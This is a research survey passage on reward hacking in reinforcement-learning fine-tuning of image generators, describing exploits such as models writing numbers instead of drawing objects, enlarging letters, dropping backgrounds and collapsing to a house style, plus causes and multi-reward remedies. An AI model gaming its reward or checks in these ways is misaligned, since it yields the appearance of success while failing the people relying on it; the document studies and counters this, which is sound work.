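The first paper on DDPO contained a clear case of reward hacking. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, using the reward based on LLaVA's descriptions of the images. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One example has the letters "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA based its count on the writing, so the image could score well with the wrong number of turtles.

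With the same kind of reward, but on prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may appear mostly as cartoons in the base model's training images, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The drift is an exploit only if LLaVA's scoring caused it.

They also measured how soon the damage begins. They trained on ImageReward with four prompts and no KL penalty, and used the aesthetic score as the held-out metric. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. Black and colleagues call this decline significant, but not severe or unreasonably fast, and the images still looked good at 20,000. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one prompt and 50 images per measurement. The paper's sample images also show the training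 at its best, because the researchers hand-picked the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated.

Clark and colleagues backpropagated through their rewards instead of using reinforcement learning, and compared the effects of different rewards on the same 45 animal prompts. HPS v2 made the pictures more colourful and less photographic. The aesthetic score improved the images at first, but the model eventually made nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Training on the CLIP score raised that score, but the images got worse after many steps.

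One experiment shows how an image can score well without satisfying a person. The generator was prompted for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded when an image classifier labelled the result a cat. The classifier relied on texture, and the animals took on cat-like textures while keeping their shapes almost unchanged.

### One generator, three rewards

These early cases come from different set-ups, which makes the rewards hard to compare. Hong and colleagues trained one generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on one set of prompts for about 3,000 steps and changed only the reward. They used three rewards separately:

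- HPS, the preference score.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in a text.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Of the eight metrics tracked, HPS, the aesthetic score, PickScore and DeQA mainly measure how good an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore, a question-answering score, measure how well the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning it generates images token by token, so evidence from it applies to diffusion models only by analogy.

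HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. Objects lost their form and their place in the scene. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of this run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. The runs that used the detector or ORM as the reward produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. The objects matched the prompt better, but the images were less varied and less realistic.

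Malformed objects appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalise such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one malformed image for the same prompt. HPS gave the sound image the higher score in 108 pairs, hardly more than the 101 expected by chance, and the aesthetic score did so in only 84. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149.

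This is good evidence that the rewards fail to penalize malformed objects. It is weaker evidence that training exploits this failure, because a small generator like Janus-Pro-1B draws many malformed objects anyway. Using a detector they built for such faults, Hong and colleagues found no meaningful improvement during any of the runs. Training therefore failed to fix the faults, but this result does not show that it caused them.

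They also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the images for realism and for consistency with the prompt, here for the 1B model and a larger one with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 7B |
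|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.242 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.296 | 0.475 | 0.416 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.291 | 0.517 | 0.445 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.321 | 0.580 | 0.442 |

On the small model, every reward improved both grades, perhaps because the model had so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helped. If GPT-4o's grades measure true quality, none of these runs counts as reward hacking, despite the garish colours and malformed limbs in the sample images. On the large model, HPS training raised the beauty grade from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism and consistency, and the weighted total fell below the base model's. This is the clearest case of reward hacking among the six runs.

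### Text rewards: large letters and little else

For diffusion models, the most complete figures come from He and colleagues. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no KL penalty in two separate runs, one for 600 steps on the OCR reward and the other for 2,000 steps on GenEval.

| Score | Base model | After OCR training | After GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
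| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIP score | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

After OCR training, the model was better at lettering, but every score other than OCR was lower than the base model's. GenEval, which measures whether the model draws the right objects, fell from 0.63 to 0.52, so the decline was not only in beauty.

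*GDRO* (2026), which compares a new training method with Flow-GRPO at equal reward, reports that Flow-GRPO makes letters larger and bolder and turns them to face the viewer, which makes them easier for the text reader to recognise. Other things in the scene shrink or disappear. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that text takes up a growing share of the image until the hacking is complete. Wang and colleagues also list gigantic text overlays among the typical results of text rewards. When He and colleagues asked for a storefront with a word written on it, ordinary GRPO produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

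Someone who asks for a shop sign may well prefer one that is easy to read, so modestly larger letters could improve the image. Enlarging the letters becomes reward hacking when the shop disappears from the image. The OCR reward compares only the recognised letters with the requested ones, so leaving out the rest of the scene does not lower the reward.

### Object rewards: the missing background

Training on GenEval instead degrades the background. Liang and colleagues found that their model, trained on GenEval alone, often drew the requested objects correctly but simplified the composition and left out the background. *GDRO* reports that Flow-GRPO's images mostly turn into flat drawings with plain backgrounds, few details and objects out of proportion. He and colleagues saw blurred backgrounds and Gibbs artifacts, which are ripples alongside sharp edges. These groups used different training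 code, so a fault in one implementation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

GenEval's prompts name one or more objects but no setting, so a plain background doesn't violate them. But they do specify "a photo of" the objects, and the detector still passes flat drawings.

The damage also carries over to other prompts, as the falling held-out scores in Liu and colleagues' GenEval run without a KL penalty showed.

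*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined the released model from that run prompt by prompt. Every image has the same pale background, and different random seeds give almost identical compositions. Although the model averages 95% on GenEval, it got worse at some of the abilities that the reward measures. For "a white sandwich", the success rate fell from 28% in the base model to 3%, whereas the model trained with the penalty reached 84%. The success rate fell by more than ten percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty and on one prompt with it.

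### Preference rewards: a house style

A preference reward scores the whole image, so removing the background is less likely to raise the score. Liang and colleagues describe the usual result as a collapse to recurring styles, colours and visual templates that the reward model scores highly.

Ban and colleagues report the most recent examples, using far stronger generators than the early studies did. They saw generators exploit preference rewards in two ways. Some reward models encouraged unrequested garbled text. Training also made images more photorealistic, even when the prompt explicitly specified a cartoon.

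The second exploit, a drift towards photorealism, is the reverse of what Clark and colleagues saw with HPS v2, which made images less photographic. Training on the aesthetic score had a similar effect to HPS v2 in Black and colleagues' experiments, where it turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. Preference training therefore doesn't produce a single look. Each reward model has learned to score certain styles higher, and a generator trained on it long enough will apply those styles to every prompt, including those that ask for something else. A developer who checks only for oversaturated colours, the best-known symptom of HPS training, could miss this drift.

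Saturated colours are also an unreliable sign of reward hacking because, according to Liang and colleagues, classifier-free guidance often causes them too. To attribute them to the reward, one has to compare the trained model with the base model at the same guidance setting.

### Stripes and grids

Some damage depends on the training algorithm as much as on the reward. *GRPO-Guard* shows images with distinct horizontal and vertical stripes from a model trained with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators. It attributes the stripes to clipping that fails to limit each update as it should.

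*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long Flow-GRPO runs without a KL penalty or classifier-free guidance. During training, a grid appears in the images, fades and comes back, and is at times very disturbing. The researchers trained their own method on the same rewards for equally long and never saw the grid. They also found that Flow-GRPO's images drifted further in style, which they attribute to noisier updates that change the model at random while the reward rises.

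Enlarged letters raise the OCR reward, so training reinforces them. The grid, by contrast, comes and goes, and the researchers infer that their combined reward probably penalises it, but not very strongly. A fault that is only weakly penalised can persist for a long time if the updates keep producing it. In such cases, a better optimiser may remove the fault without any change to the reward.

### Which rewards do more damage, and how soon?

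Liang and colleagues judge that hacking is typically more severe with verifiable rewards than with preference rewards, and that it can emerge very early in training. They base this on looking at images. The available scores mostly agree about severity. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) lists Flow-GRPO's results without a KL penalty for three rewards, which can be set beside the base model's scores from Liu and colleagues:

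| Reward used in training | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| OCR | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| PickScore | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |

Training on either verifiable reward lowered all three scores, while training on PickScore raised them. Some of that gain may occur because the metrics resemble PickScore, although DeQA, which rates image quality rather than predicting people's choices, also rose slightly. The comparison also favours preference rewards because it doesn't measure loss of diversity, the damage they are best known for.

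The ranking of the two verifiable rewards, GenEval and OCR, is less stable. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reimplemented Flow-GRPO and found that the DeQA score was lowest after OCR training, at 3.46. It was 3.86 after GenEval training, close to the 3.97 after PickScore training. In He and colleagues' runs, GenEval training lowered HPSv3 and diversity more, while OCR training lowered the aesthetic score and ImageReward more. The OCR run took less than a third as many steps, and per hundred steps HPSv3 fell by about 0.26 in the OCR run and 0.15 in the GenEval run.

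The evidence conflicts on which reward fails first. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, it was the preference reward. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200, while they could plot the detector and ORM runs to the end. Liang and colleagues report the opposite, though Janus-Pro's different design may explain the discrepancy.

Step counts can also mislead, because the number of images per step varies widely. Black and colleagues scored 256 images per step in their main experiments, so if the wolf experiment did the same, its 25,000 images amount to about 100 steps. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they generated 384 images per iteration for preference rewards and 3,840 for verifiable ones, because smaller batches had made training unstable. After the same number of iterations, a model trained on GenEval, a verifiable reward, had learned from ten times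 as many scored images as one trained on HPS, a preference reward. Some of the early and severe hacking they saw under verifiable rewards may therefore reflect more effective optimisation rather than a reward that is easier to exploit.

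## Why does training find these shortcuts, and why might a second reward block them?

Four causes help explain the damage. Two come from the rewards: a rule-based reward checks only one property, and a learned scorer is unreliable on images unlike its training data. The other two come from the training. It reinforces images that are scored too high by mistake as well as good ones, and in GRPO it also inflates trivial differences between scores.

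### Rules that check one property

The OCR reward gives an image of a busy street and an image of a blank wall the same score if the sign in each has the correct text. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call a set of outputs with the same score an equivalence class. The evaluator compresses many properties into one number, and training treats all outputs with the same number as equally good.

Background detail probably disappears because images with plain backgrounds tend to have more readable text. Suppose half the images for a prompt have plain backgrounds, and the OCR reward averages 0.9 on those and 0.7 on the others because clutter causes misreadings. The group's mean is 0.8, so the plain images have positive advantages on average and the detailed ones have negative advantages. Because an image's advantage applies to all its denoising steps, training makes plain backgrounds more likely,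 even though the reward doesn't measure them.

Some image properties don't affect the score, so they can drift in any direction. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) used policy gradients to train a fast generator to imitate a slower one. The reward compared the two generators' images using the features of frozen vision networks such as CLIP. Small changes that don't alter those features don't alter the reward either, and the paper describes the generator as drifting in these directions once the reward stops improving elsewhere.

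### Learned scorers on unfamiliar images

A preference reward model scores the whole image, so it has fewer such gaps. But it was trained on a finite set of images, and He and colleagues argue that it is accurate only on images like those. Fine-tuning changes the generator's images, and the further they move from that set, the more the reward model has to extrapolate.

A reward model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to how it will score new kinds of output. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several language tasks and model sizes, using the same data but different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons; on summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But after the researchers trained a language model on one of these rewards, the 25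 models' rankings of its outputs differed more than before, because the preference data had not determined how to score the new kinds of text.

*CoRe* (2026) trained a video diffusion model against a frozen scorer. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23 and the amount of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. By step 500, the scorer rated generated videos above real ones. This run also included ordinary flow-matching training to keep the generator close to real data. Without that training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

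Switching scorers does not necessarily help. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two Flow-GRPO runs, one with a scorer built on a diffusion model and the other with one built on a vision-language model. Reward hacking emerged at a similar stage in both runs, which the paper marks at step 1,020. Faces and objects became frontal and rigid, invented details accumulated, and the images followed the prompt less closely.

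### High scores and scoring errors

Even on familiar images, picking the highest scores also picks scoring errors. Write an image's score as $s=q+e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the scorer's error, which averages zero. An image can come top of its group because $q$ is high or because $e$ is. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, then the expected error in an image with score $s$ is

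$$\mathbb E[e\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. With equal standard deviations, half of any lead over the average image is error. An image that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better.

This makes progress slower than the score indicates, but it does not make the images worse, because the other half of the lead is real. For selection to lower quality, quality and error have to pull against each other, as they do when removing the background makes the text easier to read. In general, higher-scoring images are worse on average when

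$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,e)<-\sigma_q^2$$

Early in training, some images are much better than others, so $\sigma_q$ is large and this condition is hard to meet. Later the images become more uniform and $\sigma_q$ shrinks, while $\sigma_e$ may grow as the images become less like the scorer's training data. If $\sigma_e$ is four times $\sigma_q$, any correlation between error and quality below −0.25 meets the condition. This pattern fits the runs in which quality first rises and then declines.

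The simplest form of maximisation is to generate $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, describes how this can go wrong. The chosen output scores higher than a fresh one with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 90% for $n=9$. But the loss in true reward, compared with a better choice, can grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$ times the scorer's typical error. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection, and each new batch comes from a model that the previous batch's errors have already shifted.

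### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it removes all information about how far apart the scores were:

| Scores of four images | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | 0.3015 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The scores in the second row are a hundred times further apart, yet the advantages are identical. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They point out that preference rewards often give nearly the same score to similar images generated from one prompt, and that the update is divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In their experiments, training on HPS v2 made images oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Sun, Wang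 and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, show mathematically that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage a biased estimate of the true advantage.

Purely random errors would do limited harm, since they would push the model in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel out, but a consistent bias pushes it the same way each time. If the more saturated of two similar pictures always scores 0.001 higher, the division can turn that small difference into a full-sized advantage on every prompt.

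The same inflation can occur with rule-based rewards late in training. Suppose 23 of 24 images spell the text correctly and one has a single wrong letter. The faulty image's advantage is $-\sqrt{23}\approx-4.8$, whether the text has six letters or sixty.

Two studies of language models partly support the diagnosis. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved quality and diversity when a learned reward gave noisy, closely spaced scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training without the division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards. The second result is weak evidence about reward hacking, because more reward hacking can also raise the training reward.

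For diffusion models, He and colleagues tested the change directly. They repeated their OCR and GenEval runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, again without a KL penalty, and left out the division:

| Training run | Training reward | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| OCR, with division | 0.93 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 18.15 |
| OCR, without division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 4.88 | 19.37 |
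| GenEval, with division | 0.95 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, without division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 15.91 |

Dropping the division improved every held-out metric and barely lowered the training reward, but most of the damage remained. In the OCR run, it recovered 0.21 of the 1.59 HPSv3 points lost in training, or 13%. In the GenEval run, it recovered 6%. The aesthetic score regained about half of its loss in the OCR run. He and colleagues conclude that the change is useful but not enough to prevent reward hacking. However, both training rewards were rule-based, and the argument about closely spaced scores applies mainly to preference rewards, so the benefit could be larger there.

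Without the division, training can become unstable when scores vary too much, and it slows down when they vary too little. Sun and colleagues therefore divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the differences between groups. They also raise each image's distance from its group's mean to a power above one, so that small distances count for less.

Sun and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev with a combination of HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score as the reward. Ordinary DanceGRPO lowered the model's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it to 0.67. On long prompts from another benchmark, UniGenBench++, the base model scored 69.22, the new method 68.32 and DanceGRPO 65.72. They attribute the new method's drop from the base model to the short prompts used in training. Because they changed two things at once, these results do not show how much the division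 contributed.

*Pref-GRPO* still divides by the group's standard deviation but replaces the scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. *Pref-GRPO* argues that this helps partly because win rates are further apart than raw scores. But if the judge ranks four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The division removes the wider spacing, so any benefit must come from more reliable comparisons.

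### Is reward backpropagation easier to exploit?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, including a policy gradient of their own, and measured the aesthetic score as well:

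| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 |
| ReFL (backpropagation) | 1.290 | 5.845 |
| DRaFT (backpropagation) | 0.818 | 5.645 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 |

ReFL reached by far the highest reward, but its images contained excessive detail and high-frequency noise, and human raters preferred the policy gradient's images. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because its reward was similar to the policy gradient's. DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the base model's while the policy gradient's rose, but on a second set of prompts DRaFT's score stayed level with the base model's. Zhang and colleagues' policy-gradient method also mixed in ordinary diffusion training to limit over-optimisation, so the use of reward gradients may not explain the whole difference.

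Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that, in theory, the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average when the reward is differentiable and the sampler is random. The estimates differ in how noisy they are. A faint pattern that raises the score is much easier to find by backpropagation, which follows the score's gradient down to individual pixels.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. They measured how far the reward drops under the worst small change to an image:

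$$S=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\epsilon$ the change and $\rho$ its maximum size. A high value means the score depends on fine details. One experiment trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with a version of DRaFT and tracked this measure. It correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. The correlations fit the explanation, but all three quantities may simply have changed as training went on. The experiment also had no policy-gradient run for comparison.

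Backpropagation probably finds fine-grained exploits faster than policy gradients do, but policy gradients can also lead to reward hacking. Generators trained with them have learned to omit backgrounds and enlarge letters, which are changes large enough to find by trial and error. Tighkhorshid and colleagues, who also used a policy gradient, saw the reward keep rising after image quality had stopped improving, so they used a held-out measure to decide when to stop training.

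### How a second reward could help

With a single reward, the highest-scoring exploit wins. If training maximises a weighted sum of two rewards, an exploit of one can still win, but only if the other does not penalise it enough. Let $w$ be the weight on a preference reward and $1-w$ the weight on OCR. Suppose an exploit scores $\Delta_{\text{OCR}}$ higher than a good image on OCR and $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ lower on preference. The good image ranks higher when

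$$w\,\Delta_{\text{pref}}>(1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{OCR}}$$

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, state the same condition for language models with any number of reward dimensions. The weighted losses on the other dimensions must exceed the weighted gain on the exploited one. The condition itself is simple arithmetic. Whether it helps depends on what the rewards measure, as three invented images show:

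| Image | OCR | Preference | Sum at $w=0$ | $w=0.2$ | $w=0.4$ | $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Legible text on a blank ground | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Glossy but malformed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When OCR is the only reward, the blank image scores highest. It ties with the good image when the preference reward has a weight of 0.4, and at any higher weight it scores lower, as intended.

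But the good image never ranks first, because the malformed one scores higher on both rewards and no choice of weights can reverse their order. When preference has a weight above 0.2, the malformed image wins overall. The second reward has then replaced one exploit with another, which is an improvement only if the user prefers a deformed picture to an empty one.

For a second reward to block an exploit, the scorers' errors must differ. Suppose two scorers' errors have the same variance $\sigma_e^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is then

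$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma_e^2$$

Averaging two scorers halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but removes only a tenth of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the earlier case where quality and error varied equally and independently, error made up half of an image's lead over the average. Adding an equally accurate second scorer reduces that share to a third if the scorers' errors are independent, but only to 47% if their correlation is 0.8.

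Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe the same idea geometrically. A generator can freely change an image in any direction that doesn't affect its score. With two scorers, it can do so only in directions that affect neither score. They add that whether adding a second scorer improves the results depends on the networks and the task.

The second reward also needs enough weight to block the exploit, and that amount varies by exploit. If the blank image had scored 0.70 on preference instead of 0.50, the weight would have to exceed two thirds rather than 0.4. But a very high weight can suppress real improvements. An image with perfect lettering and slightly duller colours might score 1.00 on OCR and 0.75 on preference, and its combined score would fall below the good image's if preference had a weight above 0.8. These numbers assume that both scores vary on similar scales, but real rewards often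 vary on different ones.

Finally, at least one reward must penalise each serious flaw. Hong and colleagues found that both HPS and an object detector largely failed to penalise malformed objects, so they trained a separate reward to detect them. Ban and colleagues likewise use their exploit detectors as rewards, but this works only for flaws that someone has already noticed. Even a reliable detector gives GRPO no signal when every image in a group has the flaw to the same degree.

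### Reward ensembles in language models

Before multi-reward training became common for images, language-model researchers had tested a related idea, an ensemble that combines the scores of several reward models trained to predict the same human preferences.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five smaller reward models on those labels, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

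- The mean of the scores.
- The lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus a penalty that grows with the variance between the scores.

The mean offers limited protection because one faulty scorer can still raise it. When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers and the labels were noisy, true reward eventually fell with the mean but not with the two more cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

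Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Summaries selected with a single reward model beat the untuned model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one. The more varied ensemble helped more, as the argument about correlated errors predicts.

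All five reward models in the ensemble rewarded some of the same exploits, so combining their scores did not stop them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They suggest that training had moved the outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

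The two studies' results probably differ partly because the errors came from different sources. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which creates no consistent bias toward lists or long answers. Human preference data can contain such biases, and every model trained on it can learn them. The studies also reached different conclusions about how to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually among the best methods and the minimum was worse. *UMM-RM* (2025), in reviewing later work on ensembles, also cites research emphasizing diverse reward signals.

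These experiments are only indirect evidence about joint training for images. All the models in an ensemble estimate the same quantity, so if their scores differ, at least one is wrong. A text-recognition model and a preference model measure different things, so an image can score high on one and low on the other even when both scores are correct, since legible lettering may make a picture less attractive. Their errors are also likely to differ more than those of five models trained on the same data. Combining HPS with PickScore is closer to the language-model ensembles, because both are CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices between images.

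## How are several rewards combined in one training run?

Most combinations pair a reward that measures one property with another that measures something the first doesn't cover. Liang and colleagues add HPS to GenEval, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) combines a text-recognition reward with CLIP similarity. *ArtChart* (2026), which trains a generator of decorated charts, pairs a text-recognition reward with a layout reward, because a correctly spelt label can still be on the wrong part of the chart. T2I-R1 (2025), which generates images token by token, uses four rewards. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) spreads five rewards over successive stages of training, and *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimises the same five simultaneously.

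| Source | Generator | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium | GenEval and HPS; in another experiment CLIP, HPS and GenEval at 1:1:1 |
| *The Image as Its Own Reward* | Stable Diffusion 3 | OCR, CLIP similarity |
| *ArtChart* | A diffusion transformer for charts | OCR, layout |
| T2I-R1 | An autoregressive generator | HPS, object detector, question-answering model, alignment judge |
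| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP score, GenEval, OCR, in stages |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | The same five, all at once |
| Ba and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS |
| Ban and colleagues | FLUX.2-dev | Preference reward, checklist of requested content, checklist of unwanted additions |
| Ban and colleagues | Ideogram 4 | The same three, plus OCR |

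Ban and colleagues added OCR for Ideogram 4 because training had damaged its lettering.

Technical reports on two general-purpose generators describe narrower reinforcement-learning setups. *Lance* (2026) uses a text-recognition model as its reward model, with 20,000 prompts that emphasise lettering. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) trains on GenEval and text rendering, with separate prompts for each, and applies reinforcement learning only to the autoregressive part of the model.

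### The weighted sum and its scale problem

The simplest method multiplies each reward by a fixed weight, adds the results and treats the total as a single reward:

$$R(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kR_k(x)$$

GRPO then computes advantages from $R$ as usual. The trouble is that rewards have different scales. An OCR reward can run from 0 to 1 within a group of images, while HPS may vary by only a few hundredths. Here are four invented images for one prompt, with both weights set to 1:

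| Image | OCR | HPS | Sum | Advantage from the sum | OCR normalised | HPS normalised | Normalised scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.04 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.96 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If GRPO normalises the sum, HPS has little effect. Training reinforces image 1, which is legible but less attractive, almost as strongly as image 2, which scores well on both rewards. Yet 0.04 is a large difference in HPS, given that Zhao and colleagues' best five-reward model beat their weighted-sum model by only 0.055 on HPSv2.1.

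The last column comes from normalising each reward within the group before adding. Training now reinforces only image 2 and discourages only image 3, because in the other two a good score on one reward cancels a bad score on the other. A weight of 25 on HPS would have produced the same pattern, since the OCR scores are 25 times as spread out. But that weight would suit only this group, because the spread differs between prompts and changes as the generator gets better at rendering text.

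Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this separate normalisation for language models in *GDPO*. They point out that GRPO loses further information when it normalises the sum. Suppose a model writes two answers, each marked pass or fail on two checks, and the worse answer fails both. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it passes one check or two. Separate normalisation gives it twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one. GDPO then normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards.

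In one of the paper's examples, three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their totals tie, so GRPO gets no training signal. GDPO gets none either, although the paper presents this as a case where it does, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added.

GDPO consistently did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on one set of competition problems. On tool use, a variant of GRPO that only dropped the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but never learned the required output format.

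Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still inflate trivial differences, and normalising rewards separately creates this risk for every reward. Ban and colleagues reduce the risk by normalising each reward over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so a group whose images barely differ on one reward gets only a small signal from that reward. They give every reward a weight of 1.

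### When the weights have little effect

Even when rewards are well scaled, their weights may not have the intended effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to raise than another, training often raises mainly the easier one, whatever the weights.

Ba and colleagues' image experiments show a similar pattern. They trained on four rewards with four sets of weights and counted how often the trained model's image beat the base model's on each reward. The HPS win rate was between 80% and 86% in every run, even when HPS had a quarter of the weight of ICT and HP. The ICT win rate stayed between 50% and 52%, hardly better than chance. HPS may be easier to raise, or differences in the rewards' scales may have had more effect than the weights.

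One remedy is to count the easy reward as zero until the hard one reaches a set threshold. For an image generator, this could mean that an image would get no reward for attractiveness until the sign is spelt correctly. In language-model tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues, this method raised performance on the prioritised objective more than giving that objective a larger weight did.

Ban and colleagues use two conditions of this kind. One is that the checklist of unwanted additions counts only for strict prompts. A language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. If a user asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a reasonable artistic choice, but it would be a fault in a picture meant to be minimalist. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model on 89.5% of the strict-or-not decisions.

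The other condition is a veto. When a detector finds a known exploit, such as unrequested garbled text, it cancels any positive preference score:

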